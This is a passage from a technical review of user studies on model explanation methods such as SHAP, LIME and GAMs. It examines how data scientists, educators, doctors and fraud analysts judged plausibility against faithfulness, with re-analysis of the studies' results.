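For the survey, Kaur and colleagues used the same census data and models, and randomly assigned respondents to one of the two tools. About half the respondents saw normal charts (51 for SHAP and 49 for GAMs). The others (46 for SHAP and 51 for GAMs) saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa. If they had done this to the loan applicant's SHAP values, the chart would have shown savings contributing two points and employment one.

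The manipulated charts were therefore certain to be unfaithful, which is rarely known of an explanation in practice. Yet respondents who saw them were not significantly less confident that the explanations were reasonable. With about 100 people in each group, the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but it could have missed a smaller one.

Respondents who saw manipulated charts had less confidence in the model. Kaur and colleagues find this reassuring because it means a chart alone was not enough to convince people. However, the model was the same whether the charts were normal or manipulated. Respondents seem to have sensed that something was wrong and blamed the model for a fault in the explanation.

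Some respondents came up with reasons for what the charts showed. One with manipulated SHAP charts wrote that a college education, full-time work, a civilian spouse and being white indicate a high income, "which makes actual sense". Another, with normal charts, approved of the model favouring widowed people, reasoning that they are likely to inherit assets. If people can justify both manipulated and normal charts, plausibility is a weak test of a chart.

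Kaur and colleagues also asked respondents what the scores on the charts represented. These are the results for both tools together:

| Type of chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Only repeated the axis title | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation of one prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| Effect of one feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Importance across the whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

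Respondents who only repeated the axis title may have understood more than they wrote, especially near the end of a survey that took 44 minutes on average. But about half the descriptions were wrong, often because the respondent mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. Someone who thinks a SHAP value is a prediction can't judge whether SHAP answers their question.

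### How people justified their trust

Kaur and colleagues observed several data scientists who trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One SHAP user guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another said they did not fully grasp SHAP values but assumed there was a good reason for showing them. None of Baghele's ten participants cited popularity as a reason for trust. Four wanted to check the explanations with colleagues on the business side, which tests whether the explanations are plausible to people with better-informed expectations.

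About two-thirds of the survey respondents rated the model as more ready than not for deployment, and the manipulated charts made no significant difference. Most gave reasons based on intuition from earlier machine learning work, such as having seen similar performance figures. Baghele's participants were much more cautious and gave their model an average of 2.85 out of 7.

More experienced survey respondents tended to have less confidence in the explanations and the model. Kaur and colleagues describe these correlations as strong, but they were only −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounted for about 3 and 7 percent of the variation. The researchers had not planned this analysis. There were also clear exceptions, such as a respondent with two months of experience who worried about the age spike and one with four years who saw no red flags in manipulated charts.

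In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (*Interpretability Gone Bad*, 2024) tested whether the charts themselves impair understanding. They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to SHAP, a GAM, one of two interactive tools, or no interpretability tool. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the same census data, again with a false spike at 38. People without a tool got 59.2 percent right in about 20 minutes, while those with SHAP got 42.4 percent right in less than 5.

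The experiment included wrong answers that were designed to look plausible, and the researchers conclude that people with charts settled for answers that seemed good enough. Combining the published accuracy scores with the counts of each type of answer gives a more mixed picture:

| Condition | Right | Plausible but wrong | Wrong and not plausible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tool (125 answers) | 74 | 44 | 7 |
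| SHAP (125 answers) | 53 | 48 | 24 |
| GAM (120 answers) | 53 | 55 | 12 |

SHAP users gave 21 fewer right answers than people without a tool, but only four more plausible wrong answers. Most of their extra mistakes were answers the researchers had not designed to be tempting, which suggests haste or confusion more than an attraction to plausible answers. The researchers' account fits the GAM group better.

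### Experts and novices

Naqvi and colleagues gave 23 data scientists a model that predicted which Titanic passengers survived. Participants explored the data and SHAP charts while thinking aloud, and could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions and discussed their approach in an interview.

Experts began with hypotheses about what should matter and used SHAP as one check among several. One described trying to justify the explanations against intuition. When the charts were unclear or did not fit their expectations, experts often dismissed them and ran their own analysis. Naqvi and colleagues found that experts were sceptical because they could not tell how SHAP calculated its values, thought simpler plots would do, and blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model.

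The third reason reverses the mistake in the 2020 survey, where people blamed the model for misleading charts. Only two experts correctly separated SHAP from the faults it had revealed. A result that conflicts with expectations does not show what is at fault. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of research on explaining language models, cites Gilpin and colleagues' point that an unreasonable explanation may reflect a problem with either the model or the explanation method.

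The other two reasons sometimes came close to choosing a method to suit the question. One expert wanted to know whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope, which a gradient is but a SHAP value is not. Another would have plotted the distribution of ages, because simpler methods can answer some questions more directly. That principle is sensible, but a plot of ages doesn't show what the model learned about the passengers.

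Novices treated SHAP as the reference. They returned to the charts before answering questions, and some trusted the charts over their own intuition, so they had little protection against misreading one. One novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, and then thought that an individual case fitted the pattern. Women on the Titanic actually survived far more often than men, as another novice read from the charts. Anyone who compared the first novice's reading with what they knew about the disaster would have looked at the plot again.

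Novices nevertheless scored higher on the quiz, averaging 80.9 percent against 74.2 percent for experts, a difference of less than one question out of ten. Naqvi and colleagues report no significance test, but chance could easily have produced this gap. The standard deviations were 16.4 and 17.3 points, which puts the standard error of the difference at about 7 points. The quiz also tested how well people read SHAP charts, which favoured those who had studied them, and novices spent 12.1 percent of their session on the SHAP tutorial, compared with 8.7 percent for experts. The scores are therefore poor evidence about whether trusting SHAP leads to better decisions than doubting it.

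The division into experts and novices is also weak. Naqvi and colleagues set the threshold for experts at 67 percent on a test of AI literacy, then reclassified people whose interviews suggested a different level. Seven of the 11 novices scored above the threshold and one of the 12 experts scored below it, although the researchers describe such cases as rare. One novice had the same score as the highest-scoring expert. All participants were between 21 and 30, and the median expert had only about a year and a half of job experience, compared with five months for the median novice.

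The interviews used to reclassify people asked about their usual workflow, so a person who described a thoughtful one may have been more likely to count as an expert. If so, the grouping itself partly produced the finding that experts have more purposeful workflows. What people did with SHAP is better evidence, because the researchers observed it after assigning the groups. Even there, the paper quotes one person as an expert whom its own table lists as a novice, and another as a novice whom the table lists as an expert.

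Subject to those limits, the study suggests that the earlier account of data scientists trusting their tools too much may describe many beginners, while more experienced people may be too quick to discard a chart. Kaur and colleagues had already seen signs of both problems. Two of their 11 participants lost patience with the tools and underused them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found a similar contrast in people who made decisions with AI suggestions. Those with prior AI experience were reluctant to change their minds, whereas misleading suggestions easily swayed those without it.

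### When plausibility is evidence of faithfulness

Experts who compare an explanation with what they know may be acting reasonably, because an explanation's plausibility can be evidence of its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two, however, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Both points matter for judging the 32 percent of answers in Krishna and colleagues' experiment that appealed to intuition.

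Suppose exactly one of two conflicting explanations is faithful. If the model is sound, a faithful explanation might look plausible with probability 0.9 and an unfaithful one with probability 0.5. If the model has learned something strange, a faithful explanation will usually look strange too, so the first probability might fall to 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, and no study has measured them. If the two explanations look plausible or implausible independently of each other, 100 such conflicts would divide as follows:

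| Which explanations look plausible | Sound model | Flawed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 45 | 10 |
| Only the faithful one | 45 | 10 |
| Only the unfaithful one | 5 | 40 |
| Neither | 5 | 40 |

Practitioners can use plausibility to choose between conflicting explanations only in the two middle rows. In those rows, the plausible explanation is the faithful one in 45 of 50 cases (90 percent) with the sound model, but in only 10 of 50 (20 percent) with the flawed model.

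More generally, let a be the probability that a faithful explanation looks plausible, and b the probability that an unfaithful one does. When only one of the two looks plausible, the probability that it is the faithful one is

a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

This is more than one half exactly when a is greater than b. So choosing the more plausible chart is better than chance only if faithful explanations look plausible more often than unfaithful ones.

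Users seldom know in advance whether a model is flawed. If one model in ten is, choosing by plausibility picks the faithful explanation 83 percent of the time in the example, which could explain why people who go by intuition rarely see a reason to stop. But when the model is flawed, they keep the wrong explanation in four cases out of five, and finding such flaws is one of the main reasons to explain a model. They can't detect the flaw from the conflict either, because in this example sound and flawed models are equally likely to produce a pair of charts of which only one looks plausible.

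The false spike in the census data shows how this could happen. A chart that faithfully reports the spike looks odd. A method that fits a straight line across a wide range of ages would smooth it away and show income rising gently with age, as most people would expect. Someone who kept the smoother chart would lose the best clue to the fault in the data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a model's true mechanism need not match what people already know.

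Plausibility can also mislead people about a sound model if unfaithful explanations very often look right. When a is 0.9 and b is 0.95, the plausible explanation is the faithful one only 32 percent of the time. Guided backpropagation may be an example, because it failed the test with random weights but its heat maps trace the outlines of objects in a picture. The stories people told about the rearranged charts suggest that b may be high for tabular data too.

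The value of a user's expectation depends on how much the user knows about the model's task. Anyone who has heard of "women and children first" has good reason to expect a Titanic model to use sex and age. The participants in Krishna and colleagues' experiment had weaker grounds for their expectations, because their ideas about crime did not concern what the model was predicting.

The argument also assumes that exactly one explanation is faithful. In the loan example, the gradient and KernelSHAP are both faithful, so rejecting the less plausible one doesn't avoid an error and only changes which question the practitioner answers. If both explanations are unfaithful, choosing the more plausible one leaves the practitioner with a wrong explanation that is easier to believe.

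### Using surprise as a prompt to investigate

An implausible explanation can be useful even if the user does not know what caused it. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, one respondent asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another questioned whether marital status should be the strongest predictor of income. Respondents with such suspicions tended to argue against deploying the model. One of Baghele's participants proposed removing the records around the spike and refitting the model. These people treated unexpected results as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the chart was wrong.

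A simple test can often show whether the chart or the model is responsible. For the census model, a data scientist could run one person's record through the model with the age set to 37, 38 and 39. If the prediction jumps at 38, the chart reflects the model accurately, and the next step is to look for an unusual number of 38-year-olds in the data. If the prediction barely changes for this person or for others, the chart is suspect.

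Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, observed eight machine learning researchers and engineers who could run tests of this sort. Participants first examined which internal components of an image model had contributed to a mistake, and could then turn those components up or down and watch the prediction change. Six of the eight based their trust mainly on how the model responded, not on plausibility alone. All eight saw the attributions before getting the controls, so some of the shift may have come from practice.

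Stating an expectation before opening the chart would make surprises more informative. One SHAP user in the 2020 study said it was hard to evaluate the tool's output without a hypothesis. Someone who has written down that income should rise smoothly with age will find it harder to decide afterwards that a spike at 38 makes sense.

People who investigate only surprising charts will miss unfaithful ones that look right. Naqvi and colleagues suggest software that prompts novices to compare SHAP's results with the raw data. For experts, they suggest showing how SHAP values change with SHAP's settings and how those values compare with the results of other methods. If such prompts also appeared for charts that nobody found odd, they could help people catch some of the unfaithful charts that match their expectations.

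## Educators asked to judge between LIME and SHAP

Data scientists who doubt their own expectations can ask someone who knows the subject better. Fifteen of the 34 people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and some participants in Krishna and colleagues' experiment wanted an expert to settle the conflict. Swamy, Du and colleagues tested this idea in *Trusting the Explainers* (2022). They used LIME and SHAP to explain models that predict which students will pass a university course, found that the two methods disagreed, and interviewed 26 educators about which explanation they trusted.

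### Five pairs of courses

Swamy and colleagues trained a neural network for each of nine courses at EPFL, a Swiss university. Seven were massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone could take. The other two were flipped classrooms, in which enrolled students watch videos and do quizzes before class. Each network used 110 features of students' online activity, such as how many videos they watched in full and how often they submitted a quiz.

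They arranged the courses in five pairs, each chosen for one main difference. Two pairs compared a flipped classroom with a MOOC on the same subject, one pair on linear algebra and the other on functional programming. A third compared courses with more and fewer quizzes per video (numerical analysis and geomatics). Of the last two, one compared runs of the numerical analysis course with pass rates of 8 and 71 percent, and the other compared English and French versions of a course on African cities.

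Swamy and colleagues ran both methods on 100 students per course, half of whom had passed, and averaged the scores. They compared the results in two ways. The first was Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features in both top-ten lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists that share five features score 5/15, or 0.33, and two random lists drawn from 110 features would average about 0.05. The second measure was Spearman's correlation between the rankings of all the features.

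Neither measure showed strong agreement between LIME and SHAP on the same course, and the choice of method affected the scores more than the choice of course did. The methods also differed on direction. For both numerical analysis and geomatics, the number of different quiz problems a student attempted was a sign of failing under SHAP, but neutral or a sign of passing under LIME.

Some of the disagreement probably arose because LIME's default setting scores only ten features per student, whereas SHAP spread small scores over many. This difference affects a correlation across all the features, because the order of features with scores near zero is largely arbitrary.

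### What the educators saw

The first five interviews were pilots, so the results come from 21 educators. All taught technical subjects at university level, and 12 had taught a MOOC. Swamy and colleagues found them through their own networks. Ten educators considered the two functional programming courses, and the other 11 considered numerical analysis and geomatics.

The interviewers asked each educator to imagine teaching one of the courses while a colleague taught the other. The educator picked the two features that best indicated success and the two that best indicated failure from a list of 11 or 8. The interviewers waited until after these choices to show three bar charts, labelled M1, M2 and M3, with green bars for passing and red bars for failing.

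Swamy and colleagues showed each educator three charts, one from LIME, one from SHAP, and one that was deliberately wrong. They made the wrong one by taking another method's results and switching features from signs of passing to signs of failing. They introduced all three as the work of state-of-the-art methods, then asked which explanation the educator agreed with most and why.

### Which explanations they trusted

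Converted from percentages to people, the choices were:

| Course | SHAP | LIME | Altered chart | Pairs of educators who chose alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional programming, flipped | 8 | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| Functional programming, MOOC | 3 | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 0 | 5 | 45% |
| Geomatics | 0 | 9 | 2 | 67% |
| All 42 choices | 17 | 13 | 12 | |

Educators chose the altered chart, which was known to be wrong, 12 times. Picking at random would have led them to choose it about 14 times, so their judgement did little to help them avoid it. With so few answers, the true rate of choosing the altered chart could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 44 percent, and there were only four charts from each method.

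SHAP also had only a small lead over LIME. Participants in Krishna and colleagues' experiment could see the methods' names, and they chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the comparisons that included it. Hiding the names from the educators may have removed the benefit of SHAP's reputation, although the two studies also used different people, data and charts.

If the educators had chosen at random, a third of the pairs would have agreed. For two of the courses, about two thirds did, so the educators had some shared sense of what a good explanation looked like. But they favoured SHAP for one of those courses and LIME for the other, so a data scientist could not have used their verdict on one course to choose a method for the next.

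Swamy and colleagues stress that only 3 of the 21 educators chose the same method for both courses. That is close to the number expected from the totals in the table, about four, if each educator judged the two courses independently. The educators had little way to do otherwise, because the method names were hidden and the labels were shuffled between courses.

Swamy and colleagues conclude that educators trusted the explanations that matched their beliefs. This is likely, because the interviewers asked educators which explanation they agreed with. But the direct evidence is weak. The features that educators had picked beforehand matched the explanation they chose in only about 26 percent of cases, and the researchers give no comparable figure for the explanations educators rejected.

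The altered chart may also have been harder to spot than its design suggests, because switching a feature's colour doesn't create an obvious mistake if the feature can reasonably be green or red. The interviewers let educators list the same feature as a sign of both passing and failing, since a long viewing time could indicate success and a short one failure. In one course, total viewing time received six votes for each.

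The 11 educators interviewed about numerical analysis and geomatics may also have judged the charts with the facts about quizzes reversed. The course data show 9.14 quizzes per video for numerical analysis and 3.89 for geomatics, but according to the published procedure, the interviewers told educators that numerical analysis had few quizzes and geomatics had many. If they did, that might help explain why five of the 11 accepted the altered chart for numerical analysis.

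### What causes success and what the model uses

Suppose regular study gets students through a course, but the network relies on whether they submit a quiz in the last week, because students who have dropped out submit none. An educator should answer "regular study" when asked what causes success, but "last-week quizzes" when asked what the model uses. If one chart puts regular study at the top and another puts last-week quizzes there, an educator who prefers the first has chosen the wrong explanation of the model, even though they are right about what helps students succeed.

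Only the question about the model concerns faithfulness. If the university retrained its network and the new version relied on different features, a faithful explanation would have to change. The educator's beliefs about students would stay the same, so the educator cannot use them to tell which explanation is faithful to which network.

In interviews about student success, educators ranked the features by what they thought indicated passing or failing before they saw any output from the model. They then said which explanation they agreed with. They knew that the charts described a network with at least 90 percent accuracy, and some may have tried to imagine how it worked. But they could not run the network or change a student's record, so they had little to judge the explanations by except their knowledge of students.

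Swamy and colleagues call expert interviews the closest approximation of ground truth. The interviews may be a good approximation of what matters in teaching, although the educators knew the courses only from a short description. But they don't show which features the network used, and neither does the network's accuracy. Many measures of online activity rise and fall together, so a network could reach 90 percent accuracy by relying on any of several combinations. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the same risk with images, where people may accept a heat map because it highlights the object they would look at, although the network is using something else.

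If practitioners chose methods by expert approval, they could end up with one that ignores the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a program that learns to write explanations from ones people have written. Its text could be convincing with no guarantee that it describes the model's reasoning.

Educators who want to improve a course also need to know what would happen if they changed it. Eighteen of the 21 proposed at least one change, such as reordering the material or spreading out the quizzes. The charts evidently gave them ideas, but even a faithful chart can't show whether the ideas would work. If the network relies on last-week quizzes because dropouts submit none, adding quizzes that week would not bring the dropouts back.

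### Software developers rating highlighted prompts

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also relied on people's sense of what is important. Its method, FeatureSHAP, explains the output of language models that write or summarise code. It divides the input into meaningful parts, such as the sentences of a prompt, removes different combinations of them and measures how much the output changes.

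Vitale and colleagues surveyed 37 people, whom they describe as practitioners, although 26 were doctoral or master's students and only 7 worked in industry. Each participant saw six examples with the most influential parts of the input highlighted. To measure faithfulness, the researchers asked participants how strongly they agreed that the most highlighted parts were the most important to the model's output. The median rating was 4 out of 5.

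Unlike the question put to the educators, this one is worded to be about the model. But the participants saw only the input, the output and the highlighting, so they could not find out which parts of a prompt mattered to the model and could judge only which parts ought to matter to a programmer. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on perception and cannot claim that the explanations match the model's internal decision-making. Participants also saw no rival explanation, so a high rating does not mean that they would have preferred FeatureSHAP to another method.

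In a test from the same paper that does involve the model, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each input, such as one about zebras navigating caves, and kept only the cases in which the output did not change. A faithful method should score this sentence near zero. FeatureSHAP gave it between 1 and 5 percent of the total on average, compared with 16 to 19 percent for random scores.

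In a harder version, the inserted text came from another programming task, and the researchers also asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to guess the importance of each part from the input and output alone. FeatureSHAP did better in six of eight statistical comparisons, but the average scores were close, at 0.9 to 3.5 percent for FeatureSHAP and 1.4 to 3.1 percent for the guesses. GPT-5-mini could do well without running the model it was explaining because the inserted text both looked irrelevant and was irrelevant. To separate faithfulness from plausibility, a test needs cases in which the model ignores something that looks important or uses something that looks unimportant.

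### Doctors who knew an explanation was unfaithful

One remedy would be to tell experts how faithful each explanation is. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tried this with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. Participants saw images that highlighted the regions supposedly influencing a model, and said whether they would recommend the model. Each explanation came with a faithfulness score from 0 to 1, the share of slightly altered images on which the explanation and the model gave similar outputs.

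The researchers invented the models, highlights and scores so they could vary faithfulness and plausibility separately. In each task, participants saw one example of every combination of score (very high or very low) and highlight (sensible or irrelevant). The researchers told them that every model was 97 percent accurate.

One task was to tell two lung conditions apart on chest X-rays, which the doctors knew how to do and the students did not. In another, the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to distinguish male from female butterflies. They taught both groups the third task, which was about butterfly species. This design helps separate the effect of expertise from other differences between doctors and students.

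In all three tasks, experts based their trust in a model on whether the highlight made sense. That is reasonable when the faithfulness score is high, because a model that relies on the wrong part of a lung deserves suspicion. But experts also trusted models with sensible highlights more when the score was close to zero, even though such a highlight gives almost no information about the model and its position should not matter.

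People without the relevant knowledge tended to follow the faithfulness score, though not all of these results were statistically significant. They may have followed it because they could not tell whether a highlight made sense and had little else to use, not because they had better judgment than the experts.

Participants judged one explanation at a time, each for a different model, so the study does not show how an expert would choose between two explanations of one prediction. It does suggest that a faithfulness score alone would not be enough.

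### Decisions that experts can make

Experts are well placed to judge whether they can understand and use an explanation. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, a 2026 pilot study, ten doctors rated SHAP charts of a whole heart disease model 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and clinical usefulness, and LIME explanations of single patients 3.1. One doctor found LIME too technical for routine use without support. These results are a good reason not to give doctors LIME charts without explanation, but they don't show that LIME's explanations of the model were wrong. The ratings also don't isolate the effect of the method, because the two kinds of chart covered different things.

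*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, argues that clinicians have no principled basis for choosing between conflicting explanations without a ground-truth explanation to compare them with. That is true of a clinician who has only the two explanation images. A data scientist who can run the model on altered records is better able to choose, and a doctor or educator can help by deciding which changes are realistic and worth testing.

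## Teams that chose or tested methods for a stated purpose

A company can measure which explanation helps its staff do their work, rather than ask experts which one looks right. Fraud analysts at an online retailer have taken part in two such tests. Other organisations have started with a particular audience or task and picked explanations to suit it.

Choosing a method by purpose differs from choosing one by question. A purpose is the decision or task that an explanation should improve, while a question specifies the quantity the user wants to know. Suppose the bank wants more rejected applicants to qualify next year. It could choose by purpose, giving its advisers different charts and counting how many of their clients qualify. If it chose by question instead, it would give every adviser the gradient, because clients need to know the effect of small changes.

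An attribution method's accuracy about the model doesn't determine whether it improves advisers' advice. A gradient can correctly show that a loan applicant should save more, but it won't improve the advice if every adviser already recommends saving. A chart of randomly chosen features contains no information about the model, yet it might improve the advice by prompting advisers to reread the file.

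### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter at the online retailer. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree in a model and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average prediction.

The retailer's model scores every transaction for fraud risk, and people review the uncertain ones. Three professional analysts who already used the system judged real past transactions, first from the details alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation as well. Each explanation listed six features in the same format, with red for those that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it.

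| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| Score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The researchers deliberately selected a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent, so approving everything would have been 50 percent accurate. Analysts who saw the score worked faster but were only slightly more accurate than that. Their accuracy was higher with explanations than with the score alone, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The three methods did not differ significantly in accuracy either, although analysts were faster with TreeInterpreter than with the other two.

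The analysts saw quite different explanations depending on the method, but the method had no detectable effect on how often they were right. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53 percent of their top six features, LIME and SHAP shared 41 percent, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5 percent. Random lists from the model's 111 features would share about 5 percent.

After each explanation, participants rated whether it covered the relevant information, helped them decide faster and was useful. Of the three methods, LIME was rated lowest for speeding up decisions, and participants did decide most slowly with it. TreeInterpreter received the most positive ratings for usefulness, although it had the lowest accuracy, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

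Jesus and colleagues suggest that analysts disliked LIME because its explanations were repetitive. LIME used only 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in 89.7 percent of its explanations. The complaint is reasonable for an analyst who wants to know what is unusual about a particular transaction, but if the model relies on the same feature almost every time, faithful explanations may have to be repetitive.

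### A second experiment, closer to the job

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran a new test with the same three analysts and the same methods. Several of the researchers had also worked on the first test. This time 15 percent of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work, and the analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 transactions.

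The researchers also replaced accuracy with an estimate of lost revenue, because some mistakes cost the retailer more than others. After consulting the analysts, they put the cost of approving a fraudulent $100 order at $300, including fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate $100 order costs $80 on average, which consists of a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing $300 in future business. A legitimate order that goes through is worth $400, again counting future business. The share of revenue lost is therefore

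(3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of legitimate orders blocked) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders).

If three of 20 orders worth $100 each are fraudulent, the 17 legitimate orders are worth $1,700. Missing one fraud loses 4.4 percent of that, while blocking one legitimate order loses 1.2 percent. Either mistake lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points.

Two further conditions served as placebos, one in which the explanation listed random features and one in which it listed irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

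| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
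| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

None of the three methods significantly changed lost revenue or accuracy compared with the score alone, and none did better than the placebos. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. On this evidence, the best choice for this purpose was to show no explanation.

LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and also the highest losses, so its ranking depends on the measure, though these differences may be due to chance. Approving every order would have been 85 percent accurate, higher than the analysts' accuracy in any condition, and would have lost about 13 percent of revenue if all orders were the same size.

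The times also depend on the researchers' assumption that each transaction an analyst passed on to someone else took ten extra minutes. The score reduced these referrals from 5.9 to 2.2 percent of transactions, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved.

Explanations made the analysts more confident but did not improve their decisions. They felt sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone, 27 percent with SHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. They also rated the information highest with LIME, the method they had liked least in the first experiment. However, the rating questions had changed since then, and the conditions ran one after another, so practice may have affected the ratings. The analysts recognised the placebo explanations as poor information, but the decisions they made with them did not cost the retailer more.

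Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Analysts caught 49 percent of the frauds with the score alone and about 39 percent with explanations. That would be a serious drop if it were real, but the sample is too small to tell whether it was.

### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to the study design. Analysts who expect most orders to be legitimate may do badly when half are fraudulent, and accuracy does not measure what the retailer cares about.

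However, the two results on explanations are closer than this account implies. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the first study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither experiment found that adding an explanation to the score reliably improved the analysts' decisions.

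The conflict is mainly about the score itself, which lowered accuracy from 62 to 51 percent in the first experiment and raised it from 77 to 82 percent in the second. One can check how much of this comes from the fraud rate by taking the first study's error rates for fraudulent and legitimate orders and recalculating its accuracy as if 15 percent of orders had been fraudulent:

| What the analysts saw | First study, as reported | First study, recalculated | Second study |
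| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Details only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

The recalculation reverses one of the first study's main findings, that analysts were most accurate with the details alone. But the score still looks harmful, so the fraud rate's effect on the calculation cannot explain why the score helped in the second study. The unusual mix of orders may have changed how the analysts used the score, or the 200 transactions in that condition may have been unrepresentative by chance. Both studies also showed analysts the details first, then added the score, then the explanations, so neither can separate the effect of the information from the effect of practice.

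### What the analysts needed to know

Both teams began with a purpose and tested popular methods against it, without first asking which quantity would help an analyst. At their standard settings, the methods may have computed the wrong quantity.

SHAP and TreeInterpreter normally explain how a score differs from the model's average. Analysts mostly review orders that score between 500 and 617 out of 1,000, while 82 percent of all orders score below 500. An explanation relative to the average therefore shows why an order looks riskier than most, which analysts already know it does. They need to distinguish fraudulent orders from legitimate ones with similar scores. Comparing an order with legitimate ones in the same score range would serve that purpose more directly. It might not help much, since the model separates these orders poorly, but it would be a fairer test of SHAP.

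Interviews after the second experiment suggest that plausibility influenced the analysts even when the purpose was clear. One said that how carefully they considered an explanation depended on whether the explanations consistently fitted their experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense and found the work went faster. The third read the explanations carefully and checked them against the data. They wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on earlier transactions and whether its reasons matched their team's usual practice.

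The analysts said that managers often adjust their goals, for example by expecting different review times around Black Friday. A method that a company picks for careful review may be a poor choice when speed matters more.

### Matching explanations to audiences

Most organisations choose a method without running an experiment. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods, and the other 30 or so discussed how their organisations used them.

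The organisations gave different audiences different explanations. Loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received feature attributions. Engineers who tested an image filter for robustness looked at the smallest change to a picture that would fool the filter. One organisation used counterfactuals for applications to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, because it wanted to flag errors and explain how to correct them. This is close to choosing a method by the question it has to answer, since applicants with errors need to know what to change.

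A company that explained credit models used Shapley values for several audiences. Before launch, risk analysts used them to check that the model relied on the same features a person would. Customer support staff could use them to tell people what had contributed to a decision. Analysts and support staff have different questions to answer, so support staff may need a different baseline.

The same company had compared Shapley values with LIME and found that LIME gave unexpected explanations that did not fit human intuition. This is one of the few accounts of an organisation facing two conflicting methods. Sampling noise, which Bhatt and colleagues mention, is a better reason to be cautious about LIME than implausibility.

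An insurer wanted to show customers how it had priced similar drivers, so it tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. The method kept returning the same few unusual drivers, because outliers affected the predictions for everyone. It may have measured influence correctly, but the insurer needed a measure of similarity. The calculations were also too slow to use with customers.

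Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations lacked a framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation. They recommend identifying who will receive it, asking those people what they need explained, and finding out what they will do with the answer. These steps should establish the question and the purpose, but an organisation would still have to work out which method calculates the answer.

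### Practitioners who wanted to ask follow-up questions

People may not know everything they want to ask until they have seen a first answer. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 14 doctors who also did research and 12 policy researchers who studied financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method.

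Twenty-four disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. One called it "extremely frustrating" to get a single explanation per prediction with no way to follow up. Twenty-four also disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was.

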